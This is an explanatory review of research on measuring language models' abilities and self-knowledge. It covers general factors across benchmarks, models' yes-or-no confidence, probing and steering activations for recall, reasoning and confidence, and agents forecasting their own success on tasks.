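Spearman's critics pointed out that tests can correlate without a single underlying ability. Thomson argued in 1916 that each test may draw on a sample of many small mental processes, and that any two samples will overlap. For language models, an even simpler explanation is that developers usually train bigger models on more text and with more computing, and all three improve nearly every score.

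Suppose knowledge and reasoning are entirely separate abilities, but both improve with the scale of training:

$$\text{knowledge} = S + u \qquad \text{reasoning} = S + v$$

Here $S$ is the effect of scale, and $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. If $u$ and $v$ have equal variance, the correlation between the two abilities is the variance of $S$ divided by the variance of $S + u$. When the variance of $S$ is three times that of $u$ or $v$, the correlation is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, about the same as in Ilić and Gignac's data. Among models of the same scale, it would be 0.

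Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that this is largely what happened. He proposes a different statistical model, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. When he applied it to results from the same leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used, the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also fitted better by measures that reward simplicity, and it predicted results on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on principal components.

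In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights in a model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, with the steepest gains below 10 billion weights. But the number of weights is a poor measure of scale, because two models with the same number can be trained on very different amounts of text. A better measure might explain more of the variation.

Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. The main component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. But companies release large and small models in the same month, so size could still explain part of the 77%. Benchmark preparation could also explain part of it, because companies train with the popular benchmarks in mind, and a developer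 with more money can prepare for all of them.

Kearns also objects that models, unlike people, are not a natural population. Companies may release only the versions that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes within months. Adding 50 tiny models to the sample will strengthen the general factor without providing any new information about the other models.

### Yes-or-no confidence from 20 models

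The same methods can show whether confidence is specific to each model. Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions each. SQuAD (with its Wikipedia passages removed), MMLU-Pro and LegalBench mostly test knowledge. MATH and Omni-MATH consist of competition mathematics, and SciCode consists of scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the model had to say yes or no when asked if it could answer it.

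Here the questions take the place of the models in the earlier analyses, and the models take the place of the tests. A high correlation between two models means they tend to answer yes to the same questions.

Ordinary correlation works badly on yes-or-no answers. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order from easiest to hardest, but one says yes to the easiest 80 and the other only to the easiest 30. Their ordinary correlation is only 0.33. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by assuming that each model has a hidden, continuous level of confidence that follows a bell curve, and says yes when that level is above its own threshold. In this example the thresholds are −0.84 and 0.52 standard deviations. If the hidden levels were unrelated, both models would say yes to about 24 questions. They both say yes to 30, the most possible, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

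On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the second accounted for far less. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, where three or four factors mattered. On these factual tasks, the models largely agree on which questions are harder and differ mainly in how hard a question has to be before they say no. These thresholds are fairly stable, since a model that said yes unusually often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. The Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. How often a model said yes was a poor guide to how often it was right.

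The shared scale also follows real difficulty only loosely. Across SQuAD questions, position on the confidence factor had a correlation of 0.59 with position on a similar factor for performance. Much of this correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. On the questions that divided the models, the correlation was 0.23. Moran and Whiting suggest that the models are reacting to surface features such as length and vocabulary.

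### Which of two models should answer

A person choosing between two models needs to know whether the more confident one is more likely to be right. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration. For each question, they calculated the difference between the two models' confidence and the difference between their results. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well these differences agreed. It is positive if the more confident model tends to do better, and 0 if there is no connection.

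The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Most of this small effect came from pairs in which one model was better overall. A model that is right 90% of the time and says yes 90% of the time will usually be both more confident and more accurate than one that does each 50% of the time, even if neither can tell which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every dataset except MATH. They conclude that Claude's assessment of itself describes Gemini's performance about as well as it describes Claude's.

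They also chose a model of middling accuracy for each set, and two for SQuAD, and asked each one the same confidence question 20 times. The table gives the AUROC for three ways of predicting which of a model's answers are right. The consensus is the average of all the models' yes-or-no answers. The last column uses a simple statistical formula based on features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as how often that reasoning contains words like "maybe", "wait" or "stuck".

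| Questions | Model | Its own answers | Consensus | Text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

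The consensus did better than the model's own judgement in every row but one, where they were almost equal. This doesn't prove that the models have no knowledge particular to themselves, because averaging 20 opinions removes a lot of random error. The text features also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers fitted the formula to examples with known results, which the models didn't have. Still, the question and the model's written reasoning together predicted its results well on LegalBench. The model's own yes-or-no answers didn't reflect that information and were slightly worse than chance.

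### Why mathematics looks like an exception

On MATH, the more confident of two models was more likely to succeed, even when their accuracy was similar. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had reasoning training showed no significant effect.

Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem as soon as they were asked whether they could. A model that has just worked out an answer has good grounds for saying yes, but this doesn't show self-knowledge, which Moran and Whiting define as judging an ability without using it. A forecast that requires doing the task also has little value for someone who wants a quick way to decide which model to use.

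Their explanation leaves a puzzle. Two reasoning models that both try a problem can get different results, and each model's confidence should reflect its own attempt, which would produce a positive τ. Perhaps both models usually answer yes, leaving too few questions on which their confidence differs.

The study also has the general weakness that a single yes or no treats 51% and 99% confidence as equal, so some individual knowledge could be lost. The responses on the mathematics and programming sets didn't fit the bell-curve assumption, so Moran and Whiting treat the factor results there as exploratory.

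### Evaluating arguments and revising answers

Confidence should also change when new evidence arrives. Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MEDLEY-BENCH* on 35 models with 130 cases from medicine, software and statistics, 100 of which deliberately had no single right answer. A model first assessed five claims about a case and gave its confidence in each. It revised its assessment after a checklist asked for its weakest claim and the best argument against its strongest one, then again after seeing the opinions of eight other AI models and a summary of the majority view. Models revised 96% of their claims with the checklist and 37% without it.

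Other language models graded much of the result. Abtahi and colleagues report that evaluation, the ability to judge the quality of reasoning, rises with size within a family of models, while control, which includes resisting unjustified pressure to change an answer, does not. Their own scores for the two families they use as examples don't support this well:

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
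| Gemma-3N 4B | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |

From GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, the evaluation score rose by 21 points and the control score by 20. In the Gemma family, both scores rose with size up to 27 billion weights and then fell. Some of these models differ in generation as well as size. Size doesn't guarantee either ability, because Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on both than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

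A general factor appears here too, accounting for 80% of the variation in the raw scores. It may partly reflect how fluently a model writes, since the same graders scored every ability. Abtahi and colleagues tried to remove it by subtracting each case's average from its scores. The correlation between the four abilities fell to −0.32, almost exactly the −0.33 that the subtraction alone would produce with four scores. They also found that evaluation was the weakest ability, relative to the others, in all 35 models. The models may really be worse at evaluation, or the graders may mark it more strictly.

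A smaller test with 11 models gives clearer evidence of differences between them. Abtahi and colleagues reversed the figures showing how strongly the majority agreed, but left the arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.2 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's moved by 11.6. This suggests that Mistral's revisions depended on the majority figures, while the other two models' revisions depended on the arguments.

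### Asking about effort and ability

Stated confidence may predict poorly because "How confident are you?" is the wrong question. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, as well as effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals. They don't claim that a model feels effort or pleasure.

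For most models, factor analysis separated ratings of competence (effort, understanding and ability) from ratings of feelings. The ratings of feelings hardly helped to predict mistakes, while effort and ability usually predicted them better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 6.7 to 10.1 points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. These gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results can never do worse than confidence alone. But adding effort to confidence also improved predictions, most of all for open models.

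The best rating depended on the kind of task. Effort was usually best on tasks that require reasoning, where a long or troubled solution is often a sign that the answer is wrong. Ability and confidence were better for recalling facts, because a model either has a fact or doesn't, and writing a wrong name takes no more steps than writing the right one.

Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones for the same tasks, so the ratings don't depend only on the task. That seems to conflict with Moran and Whiting's finding that self-assessments are mostly shared across models. But these models rated their effort after answering, when they could draw on their own written attempt, whereas Moran and Whiting asked beforehand.

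Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked the models to reflect before answering hard questions, and allowed them to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. Among the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after reflecting on its confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.0% after reflecting on effort, because it almost never declined.

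### From a group to a single model

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't show where one model's score came from. If developers trained model A on near-copies of every test in a study, it could get the same factor score as model B, even if B had far more reasoning capacity.

Correlations across models don't reveal an ability or fault that every model has equally. If all 20 models in a study overstated their confidence in every answer by 20 points, every correlation would be the same as if they hadn't.

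A relationship found across many models may not hold when one model changes. Knowledge and reasoning rise together across hundreds of models, but from GPT-4 to GPT-5, reasoning rose much more than knowledge in scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. A developer can't learn from a strong general factor whether more pre-training or more reinforcement-learning practice would improve a particular model's reasoning.

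Averages over many models can also hide exceptions. Moran and Whiting's 20 models form 190 pairs, and an average τ near zero does not rule out that a few models judge their own strengths accurately. Training can improve a model's self-assessment, as Park and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

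## Looking for knowledge, reasoning and confidence inside the network

Models A and B look the same from outside, but with an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. They look for a pattern in those numbers that separates recalled answers from worked-out ones, or right answers from wrong ones. Then they change the pattern and see whether the output changes too.

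### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation. The model computes the logits from the activation after the last layer.

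We can treat an activation as a point in space and describe patterns among activations as directions. The simplest way to find a direction is to run two groups of questions through the model and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 1) on reasoning questions and (1, 1) on recall questions. The difference is (3, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. A new question with the activation (3.5, 6) falls on the reasoning side, because its first number is above 2.5, the midpoint between the two averages.

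A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, researchers fit

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(h \cdot d + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the direction, $b$ is a constant, and $h \cdot d$ means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

A probe that predicts well shows that the activation contains the information, but the model's later layers may not use it. Activations also reflect a question's length, topic and language, so if the hard questions in a set are longer than the easy ones, a probe for failure may be measuring length.

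Steering tests whether a direction can affect the output. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Ablation removes the part of the activation along the direction. In the example, steering with $\alpha = 1$ turns (3.5, 6) into (6.5, 6), and ablation turns it into (0, 6). If steering changes the output, the direction is sufficient to influence it. But strong steering can create activations that never occur in normal use, so the model may not ordinarily rely on that direction. If ablation changes the output, the original output depended on the direction. If it doesn't, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

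### One direction for recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim that one direction separates recall from reasoning in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o rated each question in MMLU-Pro from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and they split the set at 0.5. They also counted two sets of school-level word problems as reasoning, and a set of trivia and a set of Chinese humanities questions as recall. To find the direction, they subtracted the average activation for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions.

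The resulting direction separated the two groups across subjects, formats and languages. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, questions' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

Steering also changed the models' accuracy. Hong and colleagues steered models towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and towards the recall side on recall questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Most other gains were much smaller, at 0.8 to 4.1 points on the GSM8K word problems and 0.8 to 2.2 points on trivia. Someone also has to know which kind of question it is before choosing the direction.

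Hong and colleagues also steered Llama on 184 questions that it had answered wrongly and that lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Accuracy rose from 0% to 21%. But it could not have fallen, because the model had failed all of these questions, and random guessing among ten options would get about 10%. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the model had used the wrong one of two modes.

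Their test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, is more informative. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, and a slight push improved accuracy on the originals. The two sets have similar topics and vocabulary, so topic and wording can't easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues suspect that GSM8K was in the models' training data and that the models answered partly from memory.

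*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) re-examined the claim in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. One direction separated the two sets as well as a probe that used all 1,024 numbers, with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that saw only the words in each question, without running the model, got 96.0%, so the direction may mostly reflect the difference in vocabulary between mathematics and trivia. Question length alone gave 65% accuracy after matching, compared with about 97% in an earlier, unmatched comparison.

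Nabi also found the direction again in a version of the model that someone else had trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. He compared the old and new directions using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Averaged over the layers, it was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. In the base model, by contrast, two different ways of estimating the direction agreed with an average cosine of 0.85, so the choice of method probably explains only part of the change. The new direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly.

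A direction found before reinforcement learning may therefore be out of date afterwards, even though the information is still there. This matters for DiRL, a training method that fixes the direction at the start and uses it throughout. Nabi didn't test whether DiRL works, and he doesn't claim that the direction causes anything. He studied only one very small model and one training run.

### Removing the weights that hold memorised text

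In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) changed a network's weights instead of its activations. They removed the parts of the network that seemed to store memorised text and measured which tasks it then did worse on. They used OLMo 2 7B, whose pre-training data are public.

To find those parts, they used curvature, which is how sharply the training penalty rises when you nudge the weights in some direction. For one memorised passage, the curvature is high, because a small nudge in the wrong direction stops the model from reciting it. But each passage depends on its own directions. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 100 along a private direction and 5 along a direction they all share. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 0.1 along each private direction and 5 along the shared one. Directions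 with low average curvature are therefore more likely to hold memorised text, and those with high average curvature are more likely to hold methods the model uses for many texts.

The full curvature of a large network is impossible to compute, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it from about 20 million tokens. They broke each weight matrix, a table of weights within a layer, into components. Each component connects one pattern in the matrix's input to one pattern at its output. Its curvature is

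$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the strength of the input pattern and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the penalty depends on the output pattern. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. If the $\lambda$ values were 3 and 1 and the $\mu$ values 4 and 1, the four products would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is already 60% of the total of 20, so they would delete the other three.

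The edit changed only three of the later layers. It reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
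| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still do logic but could no longer recite memorized text, which is evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different weights. It also retained common facts much better than rare ones. Its accuracy in naming a country's largest city hardly changed, while its accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

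The result for mathematics conflicts with a simple division between recall and reasoning. Hong and colleagues put word problems in the reasoning group, but here the edit harmed performance on mathematics more than on factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open two possible explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need specialised machinery that few other tasks use.

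A task can also be sensitive to damage without depending on memory. Arithmetic has to be exact, so even a small disturbance to a real method of adding could ruin the answer, while a multiple-choice logic question may tolerate it. The edit could also make well-learned memories look like reasoning. Model A trained on thousands of near-copies of the test questions, and what it memorized from them might survive the edit, as facts about the largest cities did.

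### A signal of whether a problem is solvable

In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that shows, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a problem. They used models with 4, 8 and 24 billion weights. From 3,000 mathematics problems, they selected 423 that the model had solved and 423 that it had not. The two groups had the same mix of topics and almost the same problem lengths.

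A linear probe on the last token of the question predicted success 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Halfway through the question, its accuracy was 65.1%. More complicated probes did no better, so whatever signal was there was simple.

Sanyal and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations on problems that the probe expected the model to fail:

| Problems | Probe's predicted chance of success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
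|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 4% → 97% | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 11% → 95% | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Programming | 8% → 96% | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | 15% → 94% | 13.1% → 13.1% |

Steering the other way, on problems the model could solve, also barely changed accuracy. On hard mathematics, the probe's prediction fell from 94% to 5%, while accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief about whether it can solve a problem is "a passive observer" of the solving.

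The accuracy figures are clear, but steering was almost guaranteed to change the probe's prediction. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation raises $h \cdot d$ by $\alpha\, d \cdot d$, so a large enough $\alpha$ can move the prediction at that point in the network as far as you like. Moving it from 4% to 97% takes an increase of about 6.7 in $h \cdot d$. The new prediction doesn't show that the rest of the network now treats the problem as solvable. A better check would be whether steering also changed the model's stated confidence.

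It would also have been surprising if steering had improved accuracy. Convincing a student that they can solve an equation doesn't teach them how. It might help a student who gives up too early, but these models had to answer either way.

To explain the result, Sanyal and colleagues compare how many dimensions the activations spread over before and during the solution. They use the participation ratio:

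$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th main direction of spread. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. The measured ratio was between 34 and 44 before the solution and between 16 and 18 during it. They take this as evidence for two systems, one that assesses the problem and one that solves it. But a process that spreads over few dimensions can still depend on one that spreads over many, so the difference doesn't explain why steering failed.

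### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy when its activations contain information about both. They tested three families of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model answered every question 50 times, and they used the share of right answers as its true accuracy on that question. In a separate prompt, the model rated its confidence without solving the question.

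In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the direction one probe used to predict accuracy was nearly unrelated to the direction another probe used to predict stated confidence. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. For comparison, two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity and found them almost unrelated. Removing the ten best directions for accuracy left the stated-confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power.

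Signals along directions at right angles can still be related. On a map, north and east are at right angles, but if most of the towns lie along a road running north-east, you can estimate how far east a town is from how far north it is. Miao and Ungar found some correlation of this kind, up to 0.40, between the two groups of directions.

They then compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with one that asked for both a rating and a solution. This time they calculated the directions by subtracting averages. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both, so higher stated confidence went with activations typical of lower accuracy.

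Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the rating. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the solution, so the written reasoning can't have caused the change. The cause might instead be the request to do both tasks, or just the different wording of the prompt.

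Steering gave them good control over the confidence a model stated. They asked each question with 11 different instructions, ranging from extreme caution to no special instruction. To find the steering direction, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated under 25% confidence from the average when it stated over 75%. Adding or subtracting this direction moved Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics between 23% and 99%. A direction learned from mathematics also worked on trivia in Llama and Mistral, but only weakly in Qwen.

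Finally, the researchers used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, and steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The activations therefore contained the information needed for a well-calibrated answer. But printing the probe's estimate directly would have been simpler, and the model still wasn't using that information by itself, because the number it wrote came from a probe trained on its right and wrong answers.

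### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence when they can decline to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to answer every question, which gave a token probability for its choice. In a separate step, it rated its confidence on a ten-point scale. The model then saw the questions again with a fifth option to decline to answer.

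GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted its decisions with

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

They measured difficulty by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options shuffled. The effect of token-probability confidence on whether GPT-4o declined was about ten times that of difficulty, or of the question's topic and wording. GPT-4o declined half the time at 77% confidence. The fitted slope for confidence alone was −4.87, which means it would decline about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and 73% at 57%.

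Stated confidence was a poorer guide than token probability to whether an answer was right, but it helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability. This held for all four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B). The correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.3 to 0.4.

GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very efficiently. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 69.1% right, only about five points better than before. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If it had declined the 56.6% of questions with the lowest probabilities, it should have got about 94% of the rest right, assuming the confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width.

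It also didn't follow stated thresholds closely. In another test, the prompt told it to answer only if its confidence was above a given level, $T$. The fitted threshold at which it declined half the time was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with confidence in percent. At 80% confidence this is 46%, so GPT-4o would often decline a question on which it was 80% confident even though the instruction required only 50%.

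To test whether internal confidence affects when a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, the one model whose activations they could change. It declined 66.5% of the questions when steered at full strength towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered equally hard towards high confidence. Most of the effect came from probability moving from the decline option to the real answers.

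This is a large effect, but the direction didn't represent confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues made it by contrasting questions on which the model strongly preferred giving its best answer to declining with questions on which that preference was weak. The direction therefore also included an inclination to decline, so adding it could change whether the model answered without changing the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

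*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a study for ICML 2026, partly avoids this problem. It found directions associated with uncertainty in the answer's logits on factual multiple-choice questions. These directions carried over to other question sets, to stated confidence and to decisions about whether to pass a question to someone else. Steering along them changed how often the model passed questions on, while ablating them had weaker and less consistent effects. The directions can therefore influence these decisions, but the model doesn't seem to depend on them alone.

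### Why solving and declining can give different results

Sanyal and colleagues found that changing a confidence signal did not affect accuracy, while Kumaran and colleagues found that changing one substantially altered the model's behaviour. These results don't conflict, because the experiments measured different things. A signal about the chance of success can affect whether the model offers a solution even if it doesn't help the model find one. The Llama study does contradict a broad reading of the "passive observer" claim, in which confidence signals have no effect on anything a model does.

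Kumaran and colleagues' figures show how this can change a test score without changing what a model knows. Steered towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Steered towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. Out of 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence steering | 20 | 14 | 67 | 6 |
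| High-confidence steering | 50 | 43 | 7 | 7 |

On an ordinary test, the confident version would score two and a half times as high as the other. With a penalty for wrong answers, their scores are almost equal. The model's competence, measured by how often it answers correctly when it may decline, depends on its confidence, although steering probably added no facts about the questions.

Miao and Ungar's results are harder to reconcile with the Llama study. They found that stated confidence and accuracy lie in almost unrelated directions, while the Llama study found that uncertainty in the answer's logits carries over to stated confidence. But logits can show little uncertainty even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model can assign high probability to an outdated fact, in which case its logits and stated confidence would agree despite the error. The models also differ in size by a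 factor of about ten, and the Llama model had post-training, while Miao and Ungar's main analysis used a base model.

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it declines to answer, even when that confidence does a poor job of separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This fits with both. A signal can affect behaviour even if it is a poor guide to accuracy, which would make a model decline the wrong questions.

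Researchers could settle most of this by steering a single model along one direction and measuring, on the same questions, its accuracy when it must answer, how often it declines when it may, and the confidence it states. If accuracy stayed the same while the other two changed, the direction would affect how the model acts on and reports its chance of success, but not its ability to succeed.

### Difficulty, size and training

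A probe that predicts success may be detecting that a question is hard for any model. For example, Sanyal and colleagues' models failed to count the whole numbers greater than 1 that divide $a^{25} - a$ for every whole number $a$, but worked out how to mix two alcohol solutions. Most people could guess, without looking inside a small model, which of these problems it would get wrong. Matching questions by topic and length doesn't remove this difference in difficulty, and Miao and Ungar's target, the share of 50 attempts that were right, itself measures how hard the question is for the model.

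Moran and Whiting's finding that models largely share one scale of difficulty makes this explanation more plausible. Researchers could test it by training a probe on Llama's activations to predict Mistral's successes. If this probe worked as well as one trained to predict Llama's own successes, both would be measuring how hard the questions are. If it did clearly worse, part of the signal would be specific to Llama.

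Kumaran and colleagues control for difficulty better, but only for the decision to decline. Their probe on Gemma's activations gave little sign of hidden knowledge about correctness. Just before the answer, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability. Sanyal and colleagues may have had better results because mathematics problems can look hard, while an obscure question about who won a prize looks much like an easy one.

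The models are also small or medium-sized by 2026 standards. The experiments that changed activations or weights used models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and GPT-4o appears only in tests that require nothing more than its output probabilities. Leading models now get far more reinforcement learning than these did. Nabi's result suggests that researchers would have to find the directions again after such training, though it came from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

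Most of these studies also read the activations at the end of the question or just before a short answer. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens after that point, and its chance of success can change at every step, for example when it finds a mistake. A probe on the question alone can't detect these changes. To track them, researchers would have to probe the model throughout its chain of thought and compare each reading with how often the model succeeds when it continues from there.

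## Asking agents to predict their own success

Researchers who can't see inside a model can still ask it how likely it is to succeed, and the question matters most for long tasks. People use agents for these tasks. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and chooses the next action. Fixing one bug in a software project can take dozens of these steps.

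Predicting success on a task like this is harder than judging a quiz answer, because an agent that hasn't started has no answer to judge. It has to predict its own conduct, including whether it will find the right file and notice its own mistakes. Small errors in estimating its accuracy per step also compound over many steps. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that puts its accuracy at 99% per step when it is really 97% will forecast an 82% chance of success and succeed 54% of the time.

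The agent can revise its forecast as it works, but good revisions follow a rule. If $p_s$ is the forecast after step $s$ and $h_s$ is everything the agent has seen by then, a well-calibrated forecast satisfies

$$E[\,p_{s+1} \mid h_s\,] = p_s$$

If an agent has reason to expect that it will be more confident after its next step, it should be more confident now. So if 40% of attempts succeed, the average forecast should stay at about 40% from the first step to the last, while the forecasts for individual tasks spread out towards 0% and 100%. If the average drifts, the forecasts were badly calibrated at some point.

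An agent may also act on its forecast by declining the task, asking for help or giving up. A bad forecast can then lead to a worse outcome even when the agent's ability is unchanged.

### Contracts with a price for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to separate the tasks better, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

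In the second experiment, the model played a contractor. It saw nine programming contracts in turn, and for each it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted, and all the earlier contracts stayed in its prompt. Half of the tasks were solvable and half were not, so the expected profit per contract was

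$$E[\text{profit}] = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

where $h$ is the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts and $f$ is the share of unsolvable ones. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and perfect judgement earns 50 cents.

The models responded very differently to their failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made about zero profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly half, and its profit rose, although its AUROC had not improved. A model can earn more this way because accepting every contract makes no use of its ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. If its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, a model with an AUROC of 0.7 earns nothing by accepting every contract and about 14 cents a contract by accepting the half it is most confident about.

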